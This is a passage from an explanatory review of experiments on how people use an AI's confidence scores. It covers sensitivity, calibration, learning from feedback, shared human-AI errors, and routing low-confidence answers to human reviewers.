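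A different experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), varied alignment, which is how well the AI's confidence fitted with the person's own. Four groups of about 100 people guessed the color of a card drawn from a pile that they could only partly see, with help from an AI. The researchers changed alignment by altering the mix of red and black cards that people saw. This affected people's evidence but not how well the AI's confidence scores separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so the experiment did not test the effect of AI sensitivity.

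### Telling people how sensitive an adviser is

In their first experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants nothing about the advisers, so they had to learn from feedback. After each set of trials, participants estimated the adviser's average confidence when it was right and when it was wrong. These estimates did not differ significantly between the sensitive and the insensitive adviser. Participants noticed that the sensitive adviser was better in some way, but they mistook this for accuracy. They rated it almost seven points more accurate than themselves, although it was equally accurate. Even so, they relied more on differences in confidence when the adviser's confidence was more informative, but not as much as they should have.

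The second experiment is a first test of Lee and colleagues' proposal that people need to know how sensitive an AI's confidence is. Before participants worked with each adviser, a screen showed them their own accuracy and average confidence alongside the adviser's. It also showed graphs of how confident each had been when right and when wrong. The researchers had taught participants to read these graphs, and people could now tell the sensitive adviser from the insensitive one.

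This knowledge helped only in some ways. People gained more from the sensitive adviser than in the first experiment (15 points against 11), but across all seven advisers, the weight they gave to advice was not significantly closer to the optimum. Their responses did come closer to it when the adviser was more confident than they were. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different people and the screen disclosed several things at once.

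Zonca and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how people combine information, rather than a lack of it. In both experiments, participants moved their answers an average of only about 35% of the way towards the adviser's, although advisers were on average about as accurate as participants. People whose own confidence was less sensitive used advice less well, even when the analysis controlled for their accuracy.

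## How people read an AI's confidence and learn to correct for it

A sensitive AI helps only if the person relies on it more when its confidence is higher. Suppose an AI is right 66% of the time and a person is right 55% of the time. If the person accepts a random 80% of the AI's answers, joint accuracy is about 64%. This is true whether the AI's AUC2 is 0.50 or 0.99, because the person ignores the AI's confidence.

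People can fail to benefit from an informative confidence score if they respond too weakly to the difference between high and low scores, or if they change their decision at the wrong score. Participants in the five-assistant experiment seem to have mostly avoided both mistakes, perhaps because they saw the right answer after every question.

### Fifty rounds of practice

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers tested how people learn to interpret an AI's confidence scores. The 200 online participants each completed 50 rounds. In each round, they watched colored dots for one second, then saw which color an AI had picked as the most common and its confidence, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The dots were a pretext, with the same number in every color, so participants could succeed only by working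 out what the scores meant.

The AI was right half the time, so a person who always gave the same judgment would be correct about 50% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of confidence score: standard, overconfident, underconfident or reversed. The overconfident and underconfident scores were the standard ones shifted up or down by a fixed amount in log-odds. The reversed scores were high when the AI was wrong and low when it was right.

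| Scores | Typical score when right / wrong | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the first three conditions, the separation was 4, giving an AUC2 of 0.998. The reversed scores had an AUC2 close to zero, but they were just as informative to anyone who read high scores as low confidence and low scores as high confidence. An ideal reader could reach 97% in all four conditions.

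People in the first three groups came within about ten points of that limit, and a consistent bias in the scores made almost no difference by the end. People believed 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the early rounds, but only 19% in the late ones.

People varied widely in how well they did with the reversed scores. Of those given reversed scores, 44% failed to get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. If those who failed averaged about 50%, the rest must have averaged roughly 84%, which is almost as accurate as the people given ordinary scores.

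### Baseline trust and the weight given to confidence

*Learning to Trust* explains these results with a model of what each person believes about the scores. Write *c* for the AI's stated confidence and *v* for the chance that the person gives the AI of being right. The model assumes that

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is baseline trust. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so *b* alone determines what the person believes at that score. *w* is the weight the person gives to the AI's confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 believes every score as reported. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts an answer less when the AI reports higher confidence.

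After each round, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference between the outcome and *v* is the error, and it changes both quantities:

change in *b* = α · error

change in *w* = α′ · error · ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The learning rates α and α′ vary between people, and each can also depend on whether the AI's answer was correct.

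On average, participants started with a baseline trust (*b*) of 0.60 and a weight (*w*) of 0.69, so they believed that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence and 89% of the time when it reported 90%. Suppose the AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence. At the rates estimated for the overconfident group (0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for weight after a wrong answer), this single mistake mostly lowers trust in the AI as a whole, with *b* falling to 0.19 and *w* only to 0.59. The person now gives the AI a 55% chance of being right when it reports 50% confidence and an 82% chance when it reports 90%.

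By the last round, *w* had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the first three groups. Baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 for people with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 for people with the underconfident one. These values imply that people began to believe the overconfident AI at a score of about 66% and the underconfident AI at about 29%. The best switch points were about 75% and 25%, so people had corrected most of the bias.

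The learned weights are still lower than the *w* of about 8 that an ideal reader of such sensitive scores would have. But in the model, a person who gives the AI an 80% chance of being right says "correct" only 80% of the time. A low weight could therefore mean either that someone doubts the scores or that they understand them and sometimes make mistakes.

With reversed scores, the people who learned ended with an average *w* of −2.15, and those who didn't ended at 0.01. The second group had stopped following the scores but had not started inverting them. Baseline trust adapted about equally fast in both groups, but after the AI's wrong answers, the learners adjusted *w* about 30 times as fast as the non-learners.

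Developers who have to choose between sensitivity and calibration have some reason to choose sensitivity if users get feedback, because users can then correct a consistent bias themselves. But the conditions here were unusually good for learning, since the scores were far more sensitive than those of real systems and participants had no answers of their own to defend.

People corrected less well in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues, where they gave their own answers first. Two of the seven advisers matched the participant's accuracy and sensitivity, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. Anyone who had fully corrected for this would have given both advisers the same weight. Instead, an extra point of average confidence increased an adviser's influence about as much as an extra point of accuracy did, despite 54 rounds of feedback with each adviser.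 People also underused the adviser's confidence on individual questions, much more than they underused their own.

### When people get little or no feedback

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when people never learn the right answers. They asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants answered 10 practice questions and then 30 more.

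In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. These participants also got feedback on the 10 practice questions, but not on the 30 that followed.

| AI's average confidence | Support | Noticed the bias | Adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | none | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
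| 70% (calibrated) | none | | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | none | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% (underconfident) | told, with practice feedback | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | told, with practice feedback | | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | told, with practice feedback | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

Without support, most people who saw biased confidence scores thought the scores were about right. They followed the overconfident AI too often and the underconfident one too rarely, and both groups gained less than people who saw calibrated scores.

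With support, most people recognized the bias, but their decisions were no better. Those with the overconfident AI rejected too much good advice. Those with the underconfident AI knew its accuracy was higher than its stated confidence, but did not follow its advice significantly more often. In both groups, people trusted the AI's answers less than people without support did, although its accuracy was the same.

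People could learn the direction of the bias from the support but little about its size, because ten questions are too few to measure it. An AI that is 80% accurate gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so a score of seven is only weak evidence against a claim of 80%. The instructions may also have led people to overcorrect, because their example of overconfidence was an AI with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap twice as large as the real one.

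This is consistent with *Learning to Trust*, where people had also learned only part of what they needed after ten rounds. It also means a warning label is a poor substitute for long experience with feedback. Neither study tested feedback that arrives late or only for some answers, which is probably the most common situation at work. They also didn't test whether people could detect a bias over hundreds of questions without feedback, for example by noticing high confidence in answers they know are wrong.

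### How a confidence label changes acceptance

People follow an AI's stated confidence even when it is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. In the logic-puzzle study by Fregosi and colleagues, all participants saw the same simulated AI, which answered 10 of 20 puzzles correctly. Each answer came with a phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The stated confidence matched the answer on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was misleading on seven, and was moderate on the other five.

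Over the whole session, these phrases therefore had almost no sensitivity. The gain was 20 points on puzzles where following the phrase helped ("calibrated" confidence) and 2 points on puzzles where it did not ("miscalibrated" confidence). The difference between these gains measures how much people relied on the phrase, not how much a better-calibrated AI would help. Some of the difference may also be due to difficulty, because the two conditions used different puzzles and the puzzles came in a fixed order.

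The effect on correct advice was especially large. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people who had started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice relative to how often they accepted it. This index, which is above 1 when rejection is more common, was 0.53 when the advice came with high confidence and 5.96 when it came with low confidence.

A similar index covers people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. A value above 1 would mean that they gave up their right answer more often than they kept it. The index rose from 0.14 when the advice had low confidence to 0.46 when it had high confidence. Confident errors misled more people, but most still kept their right answer.

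Participants also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. Whether the confidence fitted the answer made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A developer who relied on such ratings would mainly learn that users like confident answers.

### When overstated confidence helps

These studies suggest that developers should calibrate an AI's confidence before showing it to users. But *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people made better final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

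They first studied how people use roughly calibrated advice. Between 49 and 79 people answered 32 two-choice questions in each of four tasks, which involved paintings, city photos, sarcastic comments and incomes. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this, but they got no feedback on individual questions. (The "AI" was really the average answer of an earlier group of people.)

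| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 76% |
| City photos | 71% | 77% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% |
| Incomes | 70% | 74% |

In every task, people would have done better by accepting all the advice. They changed their answers only about half the time they received advice, even though a sliding scale let them make small adjustments.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then trained a model to predict how people respond to advice, and used it to find a better way to display the AI's confidence. They limited the search to a simple rule:

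displayed log-odds = α · original log-odds + β.

With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. The rule changes neither the AI's answers nor its AUC2. In tests with hundreds of new participants, the altered scores improved final accuracy and made people more confident. The researchers acknowledge that this can mislead users and say the method is not suitable for practical use.

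Both findings can hold because overstated confidence makes people accept more advice, which helps people who accept too little and harms those who already accept enough. How much it helps also depends on how good the advice is. If their errors are independent, an 80% accurate AI advising a 70% accurate person is right in 63% of the disagreements where one of them is right. For the 70% accurate AI and 65% accurate people in the study by Li and colleagues, the figure is only 56%, so those people had less to gain from accepting more advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their alterations to how people responded, while Li and colleagues moved the average confidence by ten points in either direction.

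People may underuse calibrated advice partly because they overrate their own answers. In the first experiment by Zonca and colleagues, participants were 69% confident on average but only 46% accurate. If they compare an AI's calibrated 60% with their own inflated 69%, they will keep too many of their own answers. Inflating the AI's confidence too would make the comparison fairer. But the benefit in that experiment was small at best. People fell 3 points short of the best possible accuracy with the adviser whose average confidence was raised, and 4 points short with the one whose confidence was lowered.

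The benefit of deliberately inflating an AI's confidence scores may also fade. In *Learning to Trust*, people who received feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds. Users who learned to discount inflated scores in the same way would lose nearly all of the benefit, and they might trust the AI less once they knew the inflation was deliberate.

### Confidence conveyed by explanations

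Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own internal confidence. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Their confidence was also worse than the model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

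When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, using more doubtful language when confidence was low, people's estimates became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model's internal confidence score can therefore be sensitive without helping users, if its explanations sound equally confident about every answer.

An explanation can also contain evidence that people can check for themselves. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that whether it does depends on the task. In one experiment, 27 people tried to identify the missing panel in visual patterns. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding an explanation made them more confident but left their accuracy about the same, at 49%.

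The results differed for logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of ten questions, and each group had 20 people.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
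| Answer and AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

With the AI's explanations, people accepted more of its correct answers and caught more of its errors, which is what a sensitive confidence score should help them do. This is probably because people can follow a verbal argument and notice where it fails, which is harder with a description of a visual pattern. The probabilities did not improve accuracy, either because people misread them or because the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Final accuracy alone cannot show which. The exact percentages are also uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

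### Wrong answers with no score at all

When an AI's answer is doubtful, sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

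In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% when they could ask one. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer automatically. Half of them gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined.

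| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI answer shown, no stakes | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, stakes | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, stakes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The advice led people to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and also where they would have answered correctly on their own. With money at stake, people resisted the advice somewhat more, but seeing it still cost them an average of about 35 cents over the six questions. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised people's average confidence in their answers from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

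Participants saw no confidence scores. The AI's recorded answers were short and specific with hardly any hedging, such as that the team wore bright yellow shirts with black trim. The display didn't distinguish the rare correct answers from the errors, so people could judge them only by their own knowledge and by how plausible the wording was. With no stakes, they mostly seem to have copied what they saw. One of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle, was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, and another, a white uniform with blue trim, came close. Copying every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and people who were shown the answers automatically scored 7%.

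Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately tested an extreme case, and note that people might respond differently to an AI that is usually right. Their experiments also cannot show whether a low confidence score would have made people more willing to say "I don't know". It might well have made them more cautious, since Fregosi and colleagues found that low confidence led people to reject even correct advice. But the score would have to be low on the questions the AI gets wrong, and it may not be when the AI confidently invents details such as a yellow uniform.

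## When the human and the AI make the same mistakes

A warning that an AI's answer is wrong helps only if the person has a better answer. Even perfect metacognitive sensitivity can't improve decisions on questions that both get wrong, so the gains that the joint accuracy formula predicts depend on its assumption that the human and the AI make errors independently.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, gets 66 right, and gives low confidence only to its 34 errors. A person who would get 55 right alone accepts the AI's 66 correct answers and answers the other 34 questions without it. If the person gets 55% of those 34 right, joint accuracy is about 85%. If they get only 6 right, because most of the 55 questions they can answer correctly are ones the AI also gets right, joint accuracy is 72%. The AI's accuracy, its AUC2, and the person's accuracy alone are the same in both cases.

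The difference is the error correlation, the degree to which the two are wrong on the same items. A common measure, φ, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, then

share of questions both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

With perfect sensitivity, these are the only errors left. For this pair, every 0.1 added to φ costs about 2.4 points of joint accuracy.

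| AI's 34 errors: person right on | Other 66 questions: person right on | Error correlation (φ) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 21 | −0.65 | 100% |
| about 19 | about 36 | 0 | 85% |
| 6 | 49 | 0.54 | 72% |
| 0 | 55 | 0.79 | 66% |

It also matters which errors an AI flags. Take the person who can correct only 6 of the 34 errors, and two less sensitive AIs that make those same errors but flag only 17 of them. Neither flags any right answers, so both have an AUC2 of 0.75. If one AI's flags include the 6 errors the person can correct, joint accuracy is 72%, the same as with perfect sensitivity. If the other AI flags 17 errors that the person also gets wrong, joint accuracy stays at 66%. The useful signal marks the AI errors that this person can correct, not just the questions that everyone finds hard. (A low score on a hard question is still a reason to look up the answer or ask someone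 else.)

AUC2 cannot distinguish these two AIs because it uses no data about the person. To check whether staff make the same mistakes as the AI, a buyer could give them a sample of questions the AI got wrong, without showing them its answers, and count how many they get right.

### How much the errors overlap

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like this on 3,957 questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. The questions came from eight datasets and included whether a factual answer is correct and whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one.

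The people were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 76% of those it got right. If Sonnet's confidence had perfect sensitivity, joint accuracy would be 78%. With the same sensitivity but independent errors, it would be 87%. Shared mistakes remove about 9 of the 22 points that perfect sensitivity could otherwise add to Sonnet's accuracy.

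People were still more useful partners for an AI than a second AI was. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The overlap also varies by subject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes one dataset on which human and AI errors hardly overlapped, although people could correct relatively few AI errors overall. Shi and colleagues left out datasets that were easy for models, so their figures may not apply to routine questions.

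A person's errors can become more correlated with an AI's when the person sees the AI's suggestions before answering. In one condition, people chose from up to three candidate answers that Sonnet had generated, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7%), but on the questions Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Results were similar with another form of assistance, which used Gemini. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the differences. If it did, it lowered the limit on joint accuracy with Sonnet from 78% to about 72%, because people could correct fewer of Sonnet's errors. This is a reason to have people answer before they see the AI's advice, as they did in Li and Steyvers's experiment with five assistants.

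### A model that includes the overlap

The 2022 model by Steyvers and colleagues estimates how much a person's errors overlap with an image classifier's. It assumes that the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every possible label of a picture. The correct label scores higher on average, but both sets of scores contain noise. This noise has a correlation ρ between the two sets, so a picture that misleads one tends to mislead the other. The classifier reports a probability for every label, while the person names one label and rates their confidence as low, medium or high. The model uses pictures with known labels to estimate ρ and the reliability of both the person and the classifier, then applies Bayes' rule to label new pictures.

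Write *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ for the strength of the person's and the machine's evidence, meaning how far the correct label's score lies above the others in standard deviations. The strength *s* of their combined evidence is given by

*s*² = (*s*ₕ² + *s*ₘ² − 2ρ*s*ₕ*s*ₘ) / (1 − ρ²).

For example, evidence of strength 1 gives 76% accuracy on questions with two options. Adding a second judge of the same strength raises this to 84% if their noise is independent. At the estimated correlation of 0.4 between a person and a classifier, it rises to 80%, and at the 0.7 between two people, to 78%. (These correlations describe the hidden scores, so they are not directly comparable with φ, which describes errors.)

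How much the weaker partner helps also depends on the accuracy gap. It adds nothing when its strength divided by the stronger partner's equals ρ. If ρ is 0.4, a person who is right 86% of the time on two-option questions gains nothing from a classifier that is right 66% of the time. If the classifier were weaker still, the best rule would count its support for a label as slight evidence against that label, which few people would think of doing.

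Steyvers and colleagues define "complementarity" more strictly than usual, requiring a person and a classifier together to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. In their data, this happened only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the classifier fell within a fairly narrow range, and their model predicts a wider range when ρ is lower. A classifier less accurate than a person could still be a better partner for that person than a second human.

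Confidence still improved accuracy despite the overlap in mistakes. On the noisiest pictures, the combined answers were 74.8% accurate. Accuracy fell to 70.1% without the classifier's confidence and to 73.8% without the person's. The classifier's confidence may have helped more because it covered all 16 labels, while the person rated only one.

### Why sensitivity had half the predicted effect

Li and Steyvers used the same pictures for the test described earlier, in which a rule combined the answers. The AI's sensitivity had about half the predicted effect in that test (0.07 instead of 0.15). When they reversed the roles to test the person's sensitivity, the effect was similar (0.06).

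A rule, rather than a person, determined whose answer to use in this test, so the shortfall can't be due to people misreading the AI's confidence. The rule's estimates of how reliable each level of confidence was also seem to come from the same pictures it was tested on, an advantage that people don't have.

Overlapping errors are a plausible explanation. In the data from Shi and colleagues, overlap reduces the maximum gain from perfect sensitivity by about 40%, not far from the halving here. But this is an inference from different tasks, and Li and Steyvers did not test it. The sample is also effectively smaller than 4,000 pairs, because the 20 classifiers are five designs, each with four amounts of training, and only 145 people labeled the pictures, although the paper counts 200 participants.

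Guo, Wu and Yiu propose a limit on error correlation above which no rule based on confidence can do better than the more accurate partner. Their formula for this limit, like their formula for joint accuracy, can give values that are too high. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a limit of 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. In their simpler version, the limit roughly equals the partners' accuracy, which is 0.8 in this example.

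Accuracy alone cannot determine such a limit. Suppose that both partners get the same 18 of 100 questions wrong, and each also gets 2 wrong that the other gets right. Their error correlation is 0.875, above the supposed limit of 0.8. But if the AI's confidence has perfect sensitivity, the person can correct the 2 errors that only the AI makes, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. The paper's fitted results are also doubtful. It reports a coefficient of 0.07 and a *t* value of 5.73 for the effect of the difference in sensitivity between partners, but Li and Steyvers report exactly the same figures for the effect of the AI's sensitivity.

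### When two sources share evidence

Shared errors also make agreement between the human and the AI less informative. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if they always flag the same patients, for example because both react to the same shadow on a scan, the chance is still 6.5%.

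A person who mistakes the second situation for the first will be far too confident. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and show that it can make an informative AI harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each average several pieces of evidence, some of them shared. The person then combines the two averages as if they came from entirely separate evidence, so the shared evidence counts twice.

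Suppose a doctor has 20 equally reliable pieces of evidence about a quantity such as tumor size, and these include 80% of the AI's evidence. The table shows the average squared error, scaled so that an estimate based on one piece of evidence has an error of 1.

| AI's evidence | Shared with doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
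| 5 pieces | 4 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 15 pieces | 12 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.043 |
| 25 pieces | 20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.040 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor slightly worse, although it has one piece of evidence that the doctor lacks. With the second, the doctor does better than either would alone. The third has all the doctor's evidence and more, so the doctor should accept its estimate. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap will stay about the same as AI improves, as long as it draws on the same kinds of data. In that case, better AI would eventually outperform people who keep double-counting the shared evidence. New sensors or new kinds of records could change the overlap.

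An ideal reader avoids the problem by knowing how the two sources are related, but people often use AI on tasks where nobody has measured this. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a person who knows only that the AI's estimates track the truth to at least some minimum degree. They asked when such a person can use the AI with a guarantee of doing no worse than by ignoring it, and of sometimes doing better. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, a cautious rule always exists: adjust your own estimate a little in the direction of whatever is new in the AI's. If the errors are positively correlated, such a rule exists only if

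γ < δ · (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error).

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. To guarantee that the AI helps, γ must be less than half of δ if half the variation in the person's estimates is error, and less than a tenth of δ if only 10% is. So it is harder to guarantee that an AI with overlapping errors will help a more skilled person.

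Byun and Wilder compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science questions and found that the two sets of errors were positively correlated. Prompting the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest that developers should train and evaluate models for the information they add to human judgment.

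### Confidence aligned with the person's own

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* proves that even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead a person who has evidence of their own. Suppose, for example, that a doctor and an AI judge whether 80 patients have a disease.

| AI's confidence in disease | Doctor's confidence in disease | Patients | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
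| 60% | low | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 60% | high | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 80% | low | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| 80% | high | 30 | 28 (93%) |

The AI is calibrated, because 24 of the 40 patients it scores at 60% have the disease, as do 32 of the 40 it scores at 80%. The doctor's confidence is informative too. But among the 30 patients for whom the doctor's confidence is low, a higher AI score makes the disease less likely. Perhaps the AI is reacting to a shadow that the doctor recognizes as an old scar. The best policy for these patients is to diagnose the disease at a score of 60% and rule it out at 80%, which is right for 18 of them. A sensible doctor would never become less inclined to diagnose as the score rises, and so can be right for at most 16.

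The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI's score separately for each level of the person's confidence. The two scores of 80% would then become 40% and 93%, and the doctor could use them without adjusting them. This requires recording the person's confidence before showing the AI's score, and having enough past cases at each confidence level.

The paper also reanalyzes the data that Vodrahalli and colleagues collected on four tasks, which involved paintings, city photos, sarcasm and incomes. Misalignment was smallest for city photos, the only task on which people with advice did better than the advice alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper acknowledges that it did not vary alignment within any one task.

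The card-guessing experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* varied how much people's errors overlapped with the AI's by biasing which cards people saw before they guessed. Three groups had the same calibrated AI. One group saw too many red cards when the AI overestimated the share of red in the pile and too few when it underestimated it, so their evidence was wrong in the same direction as the AI's estimate. Alignment was lowest in this group. Another group saw cards biased in the opposite direction, and the third saw an unbiased sample.

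This makes the experiment a rare direct test of shared mistakes, with the AI's confidence held constant. When people's first guess was not the best one, the groups without shared errors switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The comparison is imperfect because changing the cards also changed which rounds people got wrong at first.

A fourth group saw the same cards as the group with shared errors, but the AI's confidence had been recalibrated to match people's own, using data from 302 other participants. Their rate of best guesses was only about two points higher. The recalibration only reduced the worst misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, so a better method might achieve more. But so far, avoiding shared errors looks more effective than adjusting the AI's confidence afterwards.

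### Measuring what an AI adds

A measure of an AI's usefulness to a particular group of people should take account of what those people already know. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose one:

added value = (best result achievable from the human's decisions and the AI's output) − (best result achievable from the human's decisions alone).

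To estimate it, they train one statistical model to predict the outcome from people's decisions and another to predict it from those decisions plus the AI's output, then compare the results. In the 100-question example, the AI would add 30 correct answers for the person with independent errors and 17 for the person who shares most of its errors, if each must choose between their own answer and the AI's. Unlike AUC2, this measure distinguishes the two cases. But it requires past human decisions on questions with known answers, and the result applies only to people like those who made those decisions.

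Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AIs gave no confidence scores, so the experiment tested added information rather than sensitivity. People saw six facts about each house, two of which had meaningless labels. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%, but by the measure, the first could reduce people's error by 4.6 percentage points and the second by only 2.0.

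In practice, the two AIs helped almost equally. The first reduced people's average error by 6.24 points (95% interval 5.99 to 6.50) and the second by 5.96 (5.68 to 6.24). The reductions can exceed the predicted values because people were not making the best use of what they already knew, and either AI's estimate could help them use it better.

The difference was larger when the display highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. With this display, the reductions were 6.94 points for the AI with more to add and 5.31 for the AI with less. If the groups were of similar size, the averages imply that the AI with less to add did slightly better with the other displays, at about 6.3 points against 5.9. People therefore seem to have benefited from the extra information only when the display pointed it out.

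People also leave much of an AI's information unused when the AI has a lot to add. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about the right answer, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%.

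## Using confidence to decide which answers a human should check

People who see an AI's confidence on every case often use it badly. An organization can instead use routing, in which a fixed rule accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above a cut-off and sends the other cases to people. For example, a company that uses AI to sort customer complaints might have its staff read only the complaints the AI sorts with low confidence.

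With routing, nobody has to interpret the score, so nobody can trust it too much or too little. Calibration also matters less, because a rule that sends the lowest-scoring fifth of answers to staff depends only on the order of the scores. The drawback is that nobody checks the confident answers, so a confident error that a doctor reading every scan could have overruled goes uncorrected.

Computer scientists use the terms "selective prediction" and "learning to defer" for systems that leave some answers to a person. The idea goes back at least to a 1970 paper by Chow on when a classifier should decline to answer. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents before companies deploy them, argues that the test must include the human review step. Sending a question to a person helps only if the person does better on it than the AI.

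### What 200 checks can find

Suppose an AI has answered 1,000 questions and got 100 wrong, and staff have time to check only the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. The table shows how many errors they would find, and how many answers they would need to check to find 74 errors, if the confidence scores followed the two bell curves in Li and Steyvers's model.

| AUC2 | Errors among the 200 least confident answers | Checks needed to find 74 errors |
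|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 740 |
| 0.76 | 51 | about 400 |
| 0.89 | 74 | about 200 |

The cut-off *t*, measured in standard deviations from the average score of the wrong answers, is the value that puts 200 answers below it:

100Φ(*t*) + 900Φ(*t* − *d*) = 200.

With a separation (*d*) of 1, for example, *t* is about 0.03, and 51 wrong and 149 right answers fall below it.

The AI is 90% accurate in every row. With higher sensitivity, the same staff can find more errors, or fewer staff can find the same number. Raising AUC2 from 0.76 to 0.89 halves the work of finding 74 errors.

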